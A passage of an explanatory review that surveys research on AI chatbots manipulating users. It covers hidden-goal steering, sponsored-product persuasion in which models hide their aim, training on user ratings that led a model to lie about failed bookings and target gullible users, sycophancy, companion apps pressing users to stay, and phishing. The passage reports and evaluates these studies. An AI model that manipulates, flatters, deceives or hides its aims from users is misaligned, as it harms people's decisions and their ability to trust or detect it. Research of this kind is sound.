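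The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but made little difference to what people did. In the policy experiments, 49 per cent of people who disagreed with the AI's goal switched sides under explicit steering and 46 per cent under non-explicit steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across three subjects and four outcomes, explicit and non-explicit steering differed significantly in only three of twelve comparisons. A developer who tested only for manipulative language would rate the explicitly steered model as far more dangerous, although both versions had similar effects on people. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the instruction clearly increased process harm but had much less effect on the researchers' stand-in for outcome harm.

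Two of the three exceptions were on health. Under explicit steering, 55 per cent of people who had preferred the other supplement switched, compared with 41 per cent under non-explicit steering. The manipulative tactics may have worked, or the instructions may have made the chatbot more engaging, since participants also rated it as more knowledgeable. It is hard to tell which, because the researchers didn't count cues in the health conversations.

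People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. The team corrected these results after finding a data-filtering error in an earlier version of the analysis.

These findings don't show that guilt is ineffective. They are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of relationships they tested. A model might also use guilt mainly on people who are already resisting, in which case resistance would explain the guilt trips rather than the reverse. To settle this, researchers would have to assign the tactics at random.

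The counts of manipulative replies are also approximate. The model that counted them was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 per cent on a set chosen to include borderline cases. When outside experts labelled a small sample of the difficult replies, their agreement with the model scored 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Experts and laypeople agreed with each other even less. The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent is probably too large for these errors to explain.

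### The comparison with a neutral chatbot

A more basic limit of Google DeepMind's human experiments is that nobody talked to a chatbot without a hidden goal, so they can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of conversation. Someone who can ask questions about two funds may understand them better than someone who reads six cards, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this could help explain the large effects on investments. The only clean comparison between chatbots is between the two versions with a hidden goal, which isolates the effect of the instruction to manipulate but not the effect of the hidden goal itself.

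The project included a neutral chatbot in simulated conversations, with a second model playing the participant. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9 per cent of the neutral chatbot's replies, 22.3 per cent of replies from a chatbot with a secret goal, and 64.5 per cent of replies from one that also had instructions to manipulate. A secret goal alone therefore led to many more manipulative tactics, but simulated conversations can't show whether those tactics would work on people.

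*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and much smaller experiment that used a neutral chatbot. In it, 233 people each worked through three imaginary decisions with GPT-4o. Some decided on purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop), while others dealt with personal problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work).

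Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one with a low price but recurring fees. For a personal problem, they were avoiding it, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself.

The neutral chatbot was told to help the user. The manipulative one had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same scoring system plus a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt trips and gaslighting.

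| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3 per cent | 61.4 per cent | 59.6 per cent |
| Purchases: shifted to the good option | 31.7 per cent | 5.3 per cent | 4.4 per cent |
| Personal problems: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8 per cent | 42.3 per cent | 41.5 per cent |
| Personal problems: shifted to the good option | 28.2 per cent | 11.7 per cent | 13.0 per cent |

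These figures come from the detailed results. The abstract gives a higher figure, 35.8 per cent, for harmful shifts after neutral advice on purchases, which would still leave a wide gap.

The hidden goal made a large difference, and adding the list of tactics had no detectable further effect. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's results, although Sabour and colleagues had only about 40 people in each group and could easily have missed a modest effect. If the pattern holds, an operator who wants to manipulate customers doesn't need to know psychology and can simply give a capable model a goal and let it work out how to reach it.

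The neutral chatbot was a helpful adviser, so the experiment compares good advice with bad advice. Part of the gap between the groups exists because people with the manipulative chatbot missed out on help. For consumer protection, this is arguably the right comparison, since people who ask an assistant for advice expect help. But no group decided alone, so the study doesn't show how many people would have been better off without a chatbot.

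The figures also overstate how many people ended up worse off. Sabour and colleagues counted a move from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, even if the new option was no worse. The decisions were also imaginary. Participants had to follow a made-up customer's needs and budget, and the products had no names to look up. Someone buying a fitness tracker with their own money might first check that it exists.

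Given a list of tactics, GPT-4o mostly chose pleasant ones. It tried to create happy associations with the harmful option in 30 per cent of its replies about purchases and 46 per cent of those about personal problems. For instance, it might ask a customer to imagine how good she will feel wearing the expensive tracker. It used guilt trips in 2 and 5 per cent of replies, respectively. This suggests that testers who look mainly for threats and pressure will miss much of what a manipulative model does, though it doesn't establish that charm works better than guilt.

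Another small study, *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), reports the largest effects for appeals to authority. It recruited only 120 people, through academic mailing lists and professional online communities, and all of them had used conversational AI before, so its results are weak evidence about the general public. The main outcome is an index that combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction, so it can't be converted into a share of people who made a worse decision.

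### Selling sponsored books

Shopping offers a more realistic test, because people can choose something they expect to receive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. They secretly picked a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so these were on average no better or worse than the others. Someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

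Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. One version of the assistant listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Because this version had no instruction to persuade, its conversations provide a comparison that Google DeepMind's experiments lacked.

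| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8 per cent | 3.6 per cent |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 per cent | 17.9 per cent |
| Same, with labels and a warning | 55.5 per cent | 35.1 per cent |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7 per cent | 9.5 per cent |

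To calculate the detection score, the researchers asked people afterwards whether the system had been biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The score is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

In this experiment, switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled that share, from 26.8 to 61.2 per cent, with no significant differences between the five models.

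Labels did little to counter the chatbot's persuasion. In one version of the experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned people in advance that the chatbot would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. In this group, 55.5 per cent chose a promoted book, 5.7 points fewer than without labels. If the labels had cancelled the persuasion, the figure would have been about 27 per cent. The 5.7-point difference could be chance, but the researchers designed the experiment to detect effects of about 10 points, so it may have missed a small benefit. The comparison is also slightly less secure because they recruited the labelled group a few weeks after the unlabelled one.

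The researchers suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. A shopper might see from a label that somebody paid to promote a thriller, but not realize that the chatbot described the competing thriller as slow for the same reason. The models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant.

OpenAI promises that advertisers won't influence ChatGPT's answers, so the experiment is less relevant to those answers than to the company's Sponsored Agents and to any online shop whose assistant recommends the shop's own stock.

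### How the chatbots steered people, and how they hid it

The strongest predictor of which conversations would succeed was the chatbot adding caveats and warnings to the books without sponsors, followed by describing those books flatly. Personalisation came third. The chatbots also praised sponsored books lavishly, but praise was a weaker predictor. If a reader asks for a historical novel, for example, the chatbot might, without saying anything false, spend a paragraph on how well the sponsored one suits her interest in Venice, then mention in a sentence that another is well regarded but some readers find it slow.

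This resembles the bank assistant that tells a saver a fund's average return but omits its worst year. Fabrication was rare, so fact-checking the chatbot would catch little of the influence. An investigator would have to compare how it described sponsored and unsponsored products over many conversations, as the researchers did. But the researchers did not assign these techniques at random, so the rankings don't prove which technique changed people's minds.

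Descriptions of sponsored books were longer than those of other books but used less analytical language. This also differs from the political experiments, where evidence seemed to account for much of the persuasion. The difference is not surprising, because few facts could prove one novel better than another. A chatbot selling mortgages might behave more like the chatbots in the political experiments.

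When the researchers told the models to hide their aim, the models toned down these techniques. The gap in length between descriptions of sponsored books and those of other books fell from 67 words to 29, and the models made less effort to disparage the alternatives. Fewer people chose a sponsored book, but the share who did, 40.7 per cent, was still 14 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot. When the models hid their aim, 14.6 per cent of people said they had noticed bias. The published scores imply that about 10 per cent said the same even when the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first.

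Hiding the aim reduced the seller's sponsored choices by about a third but roughly halved the detection score. A large retailer that wants customers to keep trusting its assistant might accept that trade-off, but a fraudster who expects to disappear next week has little reason to.

### How much the shoppers cared

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that participants were genuinely convinced, since people who had merely gone along with the chatbot should have been more likely to take the dollar.

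Another reading is that most participants didn't care much which book they got, which presumably made their choices easier to steer. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen. The result is good evidence about novels and other small purchases, but it can't show that a chatbot would redirect most people's choice of pension or surgeon.

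The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each version where the chatbot tried to persuade them, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and barely changed with the search page. Some people evidently objected to the influence once they understood it, although most were content with the result. The group that had seen warnings and labels throughout reacted as strongly as the others, which suggests that they hadn't learned what they wanted to know from the labels.

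The influence could be stronger outside an experiment, because a real advertiser would match books to readers instead of promoting them at random, and a chatbot that had given good recommendations for a year would have earned more trust. But a reader who disliked three recommended novels in a row might stop listening.

### Assistants that write alongside people

AI can also covertly influence people who have not asked it for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and the opinions the writers reported in a survey afterwards. Marcus cited research of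 this kind to the Senate in May 2023.

That experiment covered a single topic and used a model now several generations old. A follow-up paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised tests in education, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026). Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift.

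*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how an AI assistant can influence writers who are free to reject its suggestions. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered which ideas they saw. For example, a woman writing about the death penalty might accept a suggestion about wrongful convictions because she finds it convincing. If the assistant never suggests anything about the families of victims, she may finish the essay without thinking about them. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

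It does point to a weakness in the vigilance that Mercier describes. People can check a claim against what they know, but they have nothing to check when an assistant leaves out an argument. The chatbots that described unsponsored books in only one flat sentence exploited the same weakness.

Writing and shopping assistants also have the advantage that users raise the topic themselves, whereas the assistant in the eight-week campaign by Velez and colleagues had to wait for its subject to come up. Hidden influence seems much stronger when the user raises the topic, but nobody has yet run the book experiment over eight weeks to see whether the influence lasts.

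### How often people notice

Most people in these experiments did not report that the AI was manipulating them. In Sabour's study, participants commented freely on the chatbot afterwards, and the researchers counted those who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

| Chatbot | Purchases | Personal problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| Hidden goal | 13.2 per cent | 8.1 per cent |
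| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 28.9 per cent | 9.8 per cent |

The groups were small, and the 28.9 per cent represents 11 of 38 people. The true rates of suspicion may be higher, because nobody asked participants directly whether they suspected anything. But most participants also called the chatbot helpful, including 79 per cent of those who discussed purchases with the version that had a list of tactics. On purchases, that version seems to have attracted more suspicion than the one with only a hidden goal, without leading more people to a harmful choice.

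People in the Google DeepMind experiments rated the two steered chatbots almost the same on policy. The one instructed to manipulate scored 3.5 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, and the other scored 3.7. People found both equally helpful, even though manipulative cues appeared more than three times as often in replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate.

People can systematically misjudge how much an AI has influenced them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes earlier experiments with simpler algorithms, not chatbots. Participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had shifted their judgements by the same amount. If this also applies to chatbots, customer surveys about undue influence will understate the effect of biased advice compared with accurate advice.

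In the book experiment, people had more trouble suspecting a bias than identifying the sponsored books. Only 22.3 per cent noticed a bias when the chatbot was openly pushing sponsored books, but those who did were right about 80 per cent of the books they named. More than half of the group given a warning and labels still chose a sponsored book, so people seem to need more than a reason to be suspicious.

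## Whether deployed chatbots manipulate users without being told to

Researchers wrote the secret goals used in the experiments, but most people talk to chatbots that nobody has told to manipulate them. These chatbots may still flatter users, discourage them from leaving or encourage false beliefs. The company may have designed the product to do this, for instance to keep subscribers. The behaviour may be an unintended side effect of training. Or users may be looking for validation and getting it. These explanations call for different remedies, and more than one can apply to the same conversation.

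### How ratings can train a model to manipulate

Carroll's diagram of incentives showed that a chatbot trained on users' ratings has a reason to work on their mood, but not that it would ever learn to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training one. They took a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training and repeated four steps:

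1. The model talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. Training makes replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.
4. The retrained model goes back to the users for another round.

Nobody told the model to deceive or manipulate, but within a few rounds harmful behaviour had appeared or grown in all four settings the researchers built.

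| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
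| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of users. Only 2 per cent were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The rest rated good advice highly.

An example shows why this didn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 people ask for advice, and two of them give a thumbs-up only for encouragement while the other 98 give one only for sound advice. A chatbot that always gives sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everybody earns two. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart, and gives each what it rewards, earns all 100, so training favours learning to do this.

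The model could target gameable users because each conversation began with a short description of the user. The gameable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave suitable advice to almost everyone else. It still learned to target them when the descriptions didn't reveal that they were gullible, as long as something distinguished them from other users. A commercial chatbot with a memory of past conversations would have many such clues.

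This makes the behaviour hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about tickets and learned to steer people away from booking, which users are less likely to notice.

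Williams and colleagues also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This looks like planning, which is roughly what Carroll and colleagues mean by intent, but Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The experiment is strong evidence that training on users' ratings can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it, but it can't show how often this happens in real products. Every user was simulated, the models were small, and the researchers admit that the feedback in the advice setting was unrealistic. Companies also combine users' ratings with other training signals, which may limit the behaviour.

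### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a milder case involving a real product, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

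The update combined several changes, each of which had looked good by itself. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

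Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's automated tests looked good too, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and has since described that decision as "the wrong call".

So users' approval was used both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had worked. A trial that measures whether people like a model can't show that the model has become too inclined to please them.

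Of the three explanations, a training side effect fits best, because OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy and the company withdrew the update within days. Deliberate choices still contributed, since OpenAI decided to add the reward and then overruled people who had doubts. The account is limited as evidence because it comes from the company responsible and gives no figures for how often the model flattered people or how many it harmed. It also does not compare the update with a version trained without the new reward, so the explanation is only OpenAI's best judgement. Nothing in the account suggests that the model singled out vulnerable users, as the simulated one did.

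### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companies that make companion apps have a clearer motive to retain users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The study collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

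| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0 per cent |
| Talkie | 57.0 per cent |
| Replika | 31.0 per cent |
| Character.ai | 26.5 per cent |
| Chai | 13.5 per cent |
| Flourish | 0 per cent |

The study's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the companion sound hurt, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

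These are shares of goodbyes, not of conversations, and most people leave a chatbot without saying goodbye. In three other sets of conversations that the researchers examined, 12 to 23 per cent contained a goodbye. If the audited apps are similar, fewer than one conversation in ten would include a manipulative reply of this kind.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built their own companion chatbot and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one did. The researchers' analysis suggests that curiosity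 and anger kept people talking, and they found no sign that enjoyment did. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of participants said again that they wanted to leave.

An extra minute and a half is a small harm, and the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time leads to dependence or longer subscriptions. The tactics also differ in how much they risk losing a company its users. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 for the neutral reply and 70 for a needy one. The hint about one more thing scored 43, about the same as the neutral reply. A company that tested farewells and kept whichever lost the fewest customers would therefore drop the needy reply and keep the hint.

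The audit does not prove that developers designed the replies deliberately, though De Freitas and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. They also say that future research needs to establish whether the replies come from the developers' instructions, from training, or from an unplanned effect of fine-tuning. Users may also contribute. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and users create the characters on Character.ai. A boyfriend character may be possessive because a user wrote him that way and other users like him.

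Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave freely, but one app with an unusual legal form can't show why others press users to stay. A better test would run the same underlying model with and without the app's system prompt. If the model stopped pressing users to stay when the prompt was removed, the cause would be the app's design. If it continued, training would be the more likely cause. At present, only the companies can easily run this test. California's new law for children requires measures against chatbots that discourage breaks, whatever the cause.

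### Emotional dependence

People can become dependent on a chatbot even if it never urges them to keep talking. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this in two linked projects. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional signs such as loneliness or affectionate language. They also received 4,076 survey replies. Most of the people they studied used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Heavy users of the voice feature were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

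A correlation between loneliness and chatbot use can indicate where to look for harm, but it does not establish the cause. The correlation could arise because lonely people seek out chatbots or because chatbots make people lonelier.

The second project was a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation topics. At the start and end, they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

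The engaging voice was this trial's closest test of design. If warmth by itself made people dependent, the group given that voice should have been the most dependent. After adjusting for time spent, it was slightly less dependent than the text group, by about 0.1 on a five-point scale. But the voice also kept people talking for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and people who talked for longer ended up more dependent. The adjusted comparison therefore leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking.

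Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so the best-known result, that heavier users finished the trial lonelier and more dependent, doesn't come from random assignment. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. And because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

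A later trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the effect of design more directly. Anna Gausen of the institute described it in a talk (Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*). About 3,500 people talked for a month to models that the researchers had adjusted internally to seek a relationship with the user to different degrees. Over the month, people wanted the AI's companionship more but enjoyed it less. They became most attached to the models that sought a relationship moderately, rather than those that sought one most strongly. Emotional conversations lifted people's mood at the time but brought no lasting benefit.

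Because the researchers controlled how strongly each model sought a relationship, this is better evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can create attachment. Gausen gave no effect sizes for these results in the talk, so the harm could be slight. People often describe a bad habit as wanting something more while liking it less, and a company that judged its product by how often people came back would mistake this pattern for success.

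### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy matters most when someone needs to hear that they are wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 widely used models thousands of descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. Overall, the models endorsed the person's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The descriptions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

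The Reddit forum's moral verdicts can be wrong, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily flattering anyone. Still, the researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgements, and the models agreed with the forum about as often as random guessing would have.

The researchers then tested the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed what they had done, or one that disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50 per cent of those with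 the sycophantic chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those with the disapproving one.

One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies contained less about the other person's point of view. The writing assistants that shifted people's opinions may have worked similarly.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither chatbot was neutral, so the gap between the groups could come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. In the experiment with real conflicts, the chatbot also received only the participant's account, and some participants who felt more in the right may well have been right.

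Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, and found smaller effects. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. This suggests part of the earlier effect came from the disapproving chatbot, although the questions differed between the two studies.

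Their longest experiment followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users spent no less time with other people, but by the end they were almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask close friends and family. The difference in satisfaction is small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it would grow, fade or lead people to neglect their friends.

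In both studies the researchers told the model to be sycophantic, so the experiments measure the effects of sycophancy, not its causes. Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. People who preferred it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was better. Nearly half chose one of the others, so a company could reduce flattery and still keep some of its users.

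Other evidence is more reassuring. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on a broad set of decisions, in which an ordinary model tended to improve people's judgement even though its language was measurably sycophantic. A model can, for example, call a plan brilliant and still point out a mistake in it. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the benefit but didn't reverse it on average. The study also found little sign that users' choices or market forces push companies towards more harmful flattery. The improvement in judgement may not carry over to quarrels and politics, where, according to the study, sycophancy could do more to confirm what people already think.

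### A small share of a very large number

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for it in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. Claude models read the conversations, so that no person had to, and rated three ways in which each might disempower the user:

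- It could distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
- It could replace the user's moral judgement with the model's, for example by declaring a partner toxic.
- It could take over a personal decision or action, for example by writing every message in a romance.

None of these is the same as manipulation, since a man who asks Claude to write to his girlfriend may know what he is doing. The study mostly measures potential for harm, because the researchers saw single conversations and not what people did next. They also counted conversations in which harm appeared to have occurred, such as when a user wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

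Of the three kinds of severe potential, the potential to distort reality was the most common. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues apply such a rate to a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, and the table extends their calculation.

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Number a day at that scale |
|---|---|---|
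| Severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality | 0.076 per cent | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048 per cent | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018 per cent | 18,000 |

If the classifier wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 50,000 of the 76,000 daily cases would be false alarms. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. The last two rows probably miss many cases, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. A rate for Claude also may not hold for other chatbots.

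The number of conversations also doesn't show how many people are affected. If the risk were the same for everyone, more than half of users who have three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, would have at least one severely distorting conversation a year. But the risk almost certainly varies, since moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1 per cent of those about software. If the risk is as concentrated as emotional use of ChatGPT, the same 76,000 conversations would involve fewer people, each exposed repeatedly.

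The study gives the best evidence that users often start the process. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, a user looked for confirmation of a belief, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. For instance, a user would describe a phone glitch as proof of surveillance, and Claude would agree in capital letters. Claude rarely made up false claims outright. Users who asked for moral verdicts on other people seldom disputed the answer.

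But this doesn't clear the companies of responsibility, because a model can refuse a request for confirmation, as a friend might, and whether it does depends on its training. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, since people don't recognize a belief as false while they hold it. Conversations in which people had acted against their values scored well below average, presumably because by then they regretted it.

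Training directly on these ratings would therefore risk making the problem worse, which fits OpenAI's experience in April 2025. Anthropic usually uses ratings indirectly, through a preference model that learns to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. When the researchers used one to choose between possible replies to 360 invented requests, the share of disempowering replies changed little. That counts against the idea that ordinary training pushes chatbots steadily towards manipulation, but it also means this method would not correct the problem by itself.

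In the rated conversations, disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know whether the models changed, the users changed, or people became more willing to confide in a chatbot.

The gravest harms are too rare for experiments like these to measure. Families have sued chatbot companies, including Character.ai and OpenAI, over suicides. Their claims about the chatbots' role are allegations unless a court upholds them, and can't be added to the rates above. The lawsuits could still produce useful evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over system prompts, test results and internal messages. Those would help to show whether the company designed a behaviour, or knew about a side effect and didn't fix it.

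### Testing for behaviour that nobody asked for

*DarkBench* by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) was an early test of models for such behaviour. It put 660 prompts to models from five companies and looked for six patterns, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and trying to keep the user talking. At least one model family did noticeably better than the rest, which suggests that developers can reduce these patterns. But the researchers wrote the prompts to draw the behaviour out, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary conversations. Companies have also replaced the tested models since then.

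Newer tests use whole conversations. Gausen describes methods ranging from automated conversations with simulated users, through expert testing and monitoring of real use, to trials with human participants. The cheaper methods, such as Google DeepMind's simulated conversations, show how a model behaves but not how it affects people, which the more expensive methods can measure. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and could block a release over a model's personality, even if users liked it.

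An AI agent with no commercial reason to retain users could also pressure people in order to complete a task. For example, it could create fake accounts to push a software maintainer into accepting its code. This would not be evidence that chatbots steer their users for commercial ends.

An average score would still hide a chatbot that behaves badly with only one user in fifty. Williams and colleagues found this behavior in their own chatbot by testing it with two users who differed only in how easily others could influence them. Testers could do the same with commercial products. A confident user and a lonely one, each with several weeks of conversations in the chatbot's memory, could ask the same question about quitting a job, and testers could compare the advice. Some difference would be reasonable, since a good adviser treats a lonely person with more care, but it would be a bad sign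 if the chatbot told the lonely user about fewer of the risks.

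## What fraud and propaganda cases show

In 2023 lawmakers worried mostly about people who set out to misuse AI, such as criminals and foreign governments. Fraud leaves clearer evidence than propaganda does. Fraud victims can usually say how much money they lost, but there is no similar record of whose views propaganda has changed.

### Phishing messages

A phishing message tricks someone into clicking a link or giving away information. Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people into four groups, sent each group a different kind of email, and recorded who clicked (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). An earlier paper, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), made a similar comparison with 112 people and gave its results as ranges.

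| Who wrote the email | Clicked in the 2023 test | Clicked in the 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scammers (control group) | 19 to 28 per cent | 12 per cent |
| AI alone | 30 to 44 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Human experts | 69 to 79 per cent | 54 per cent |
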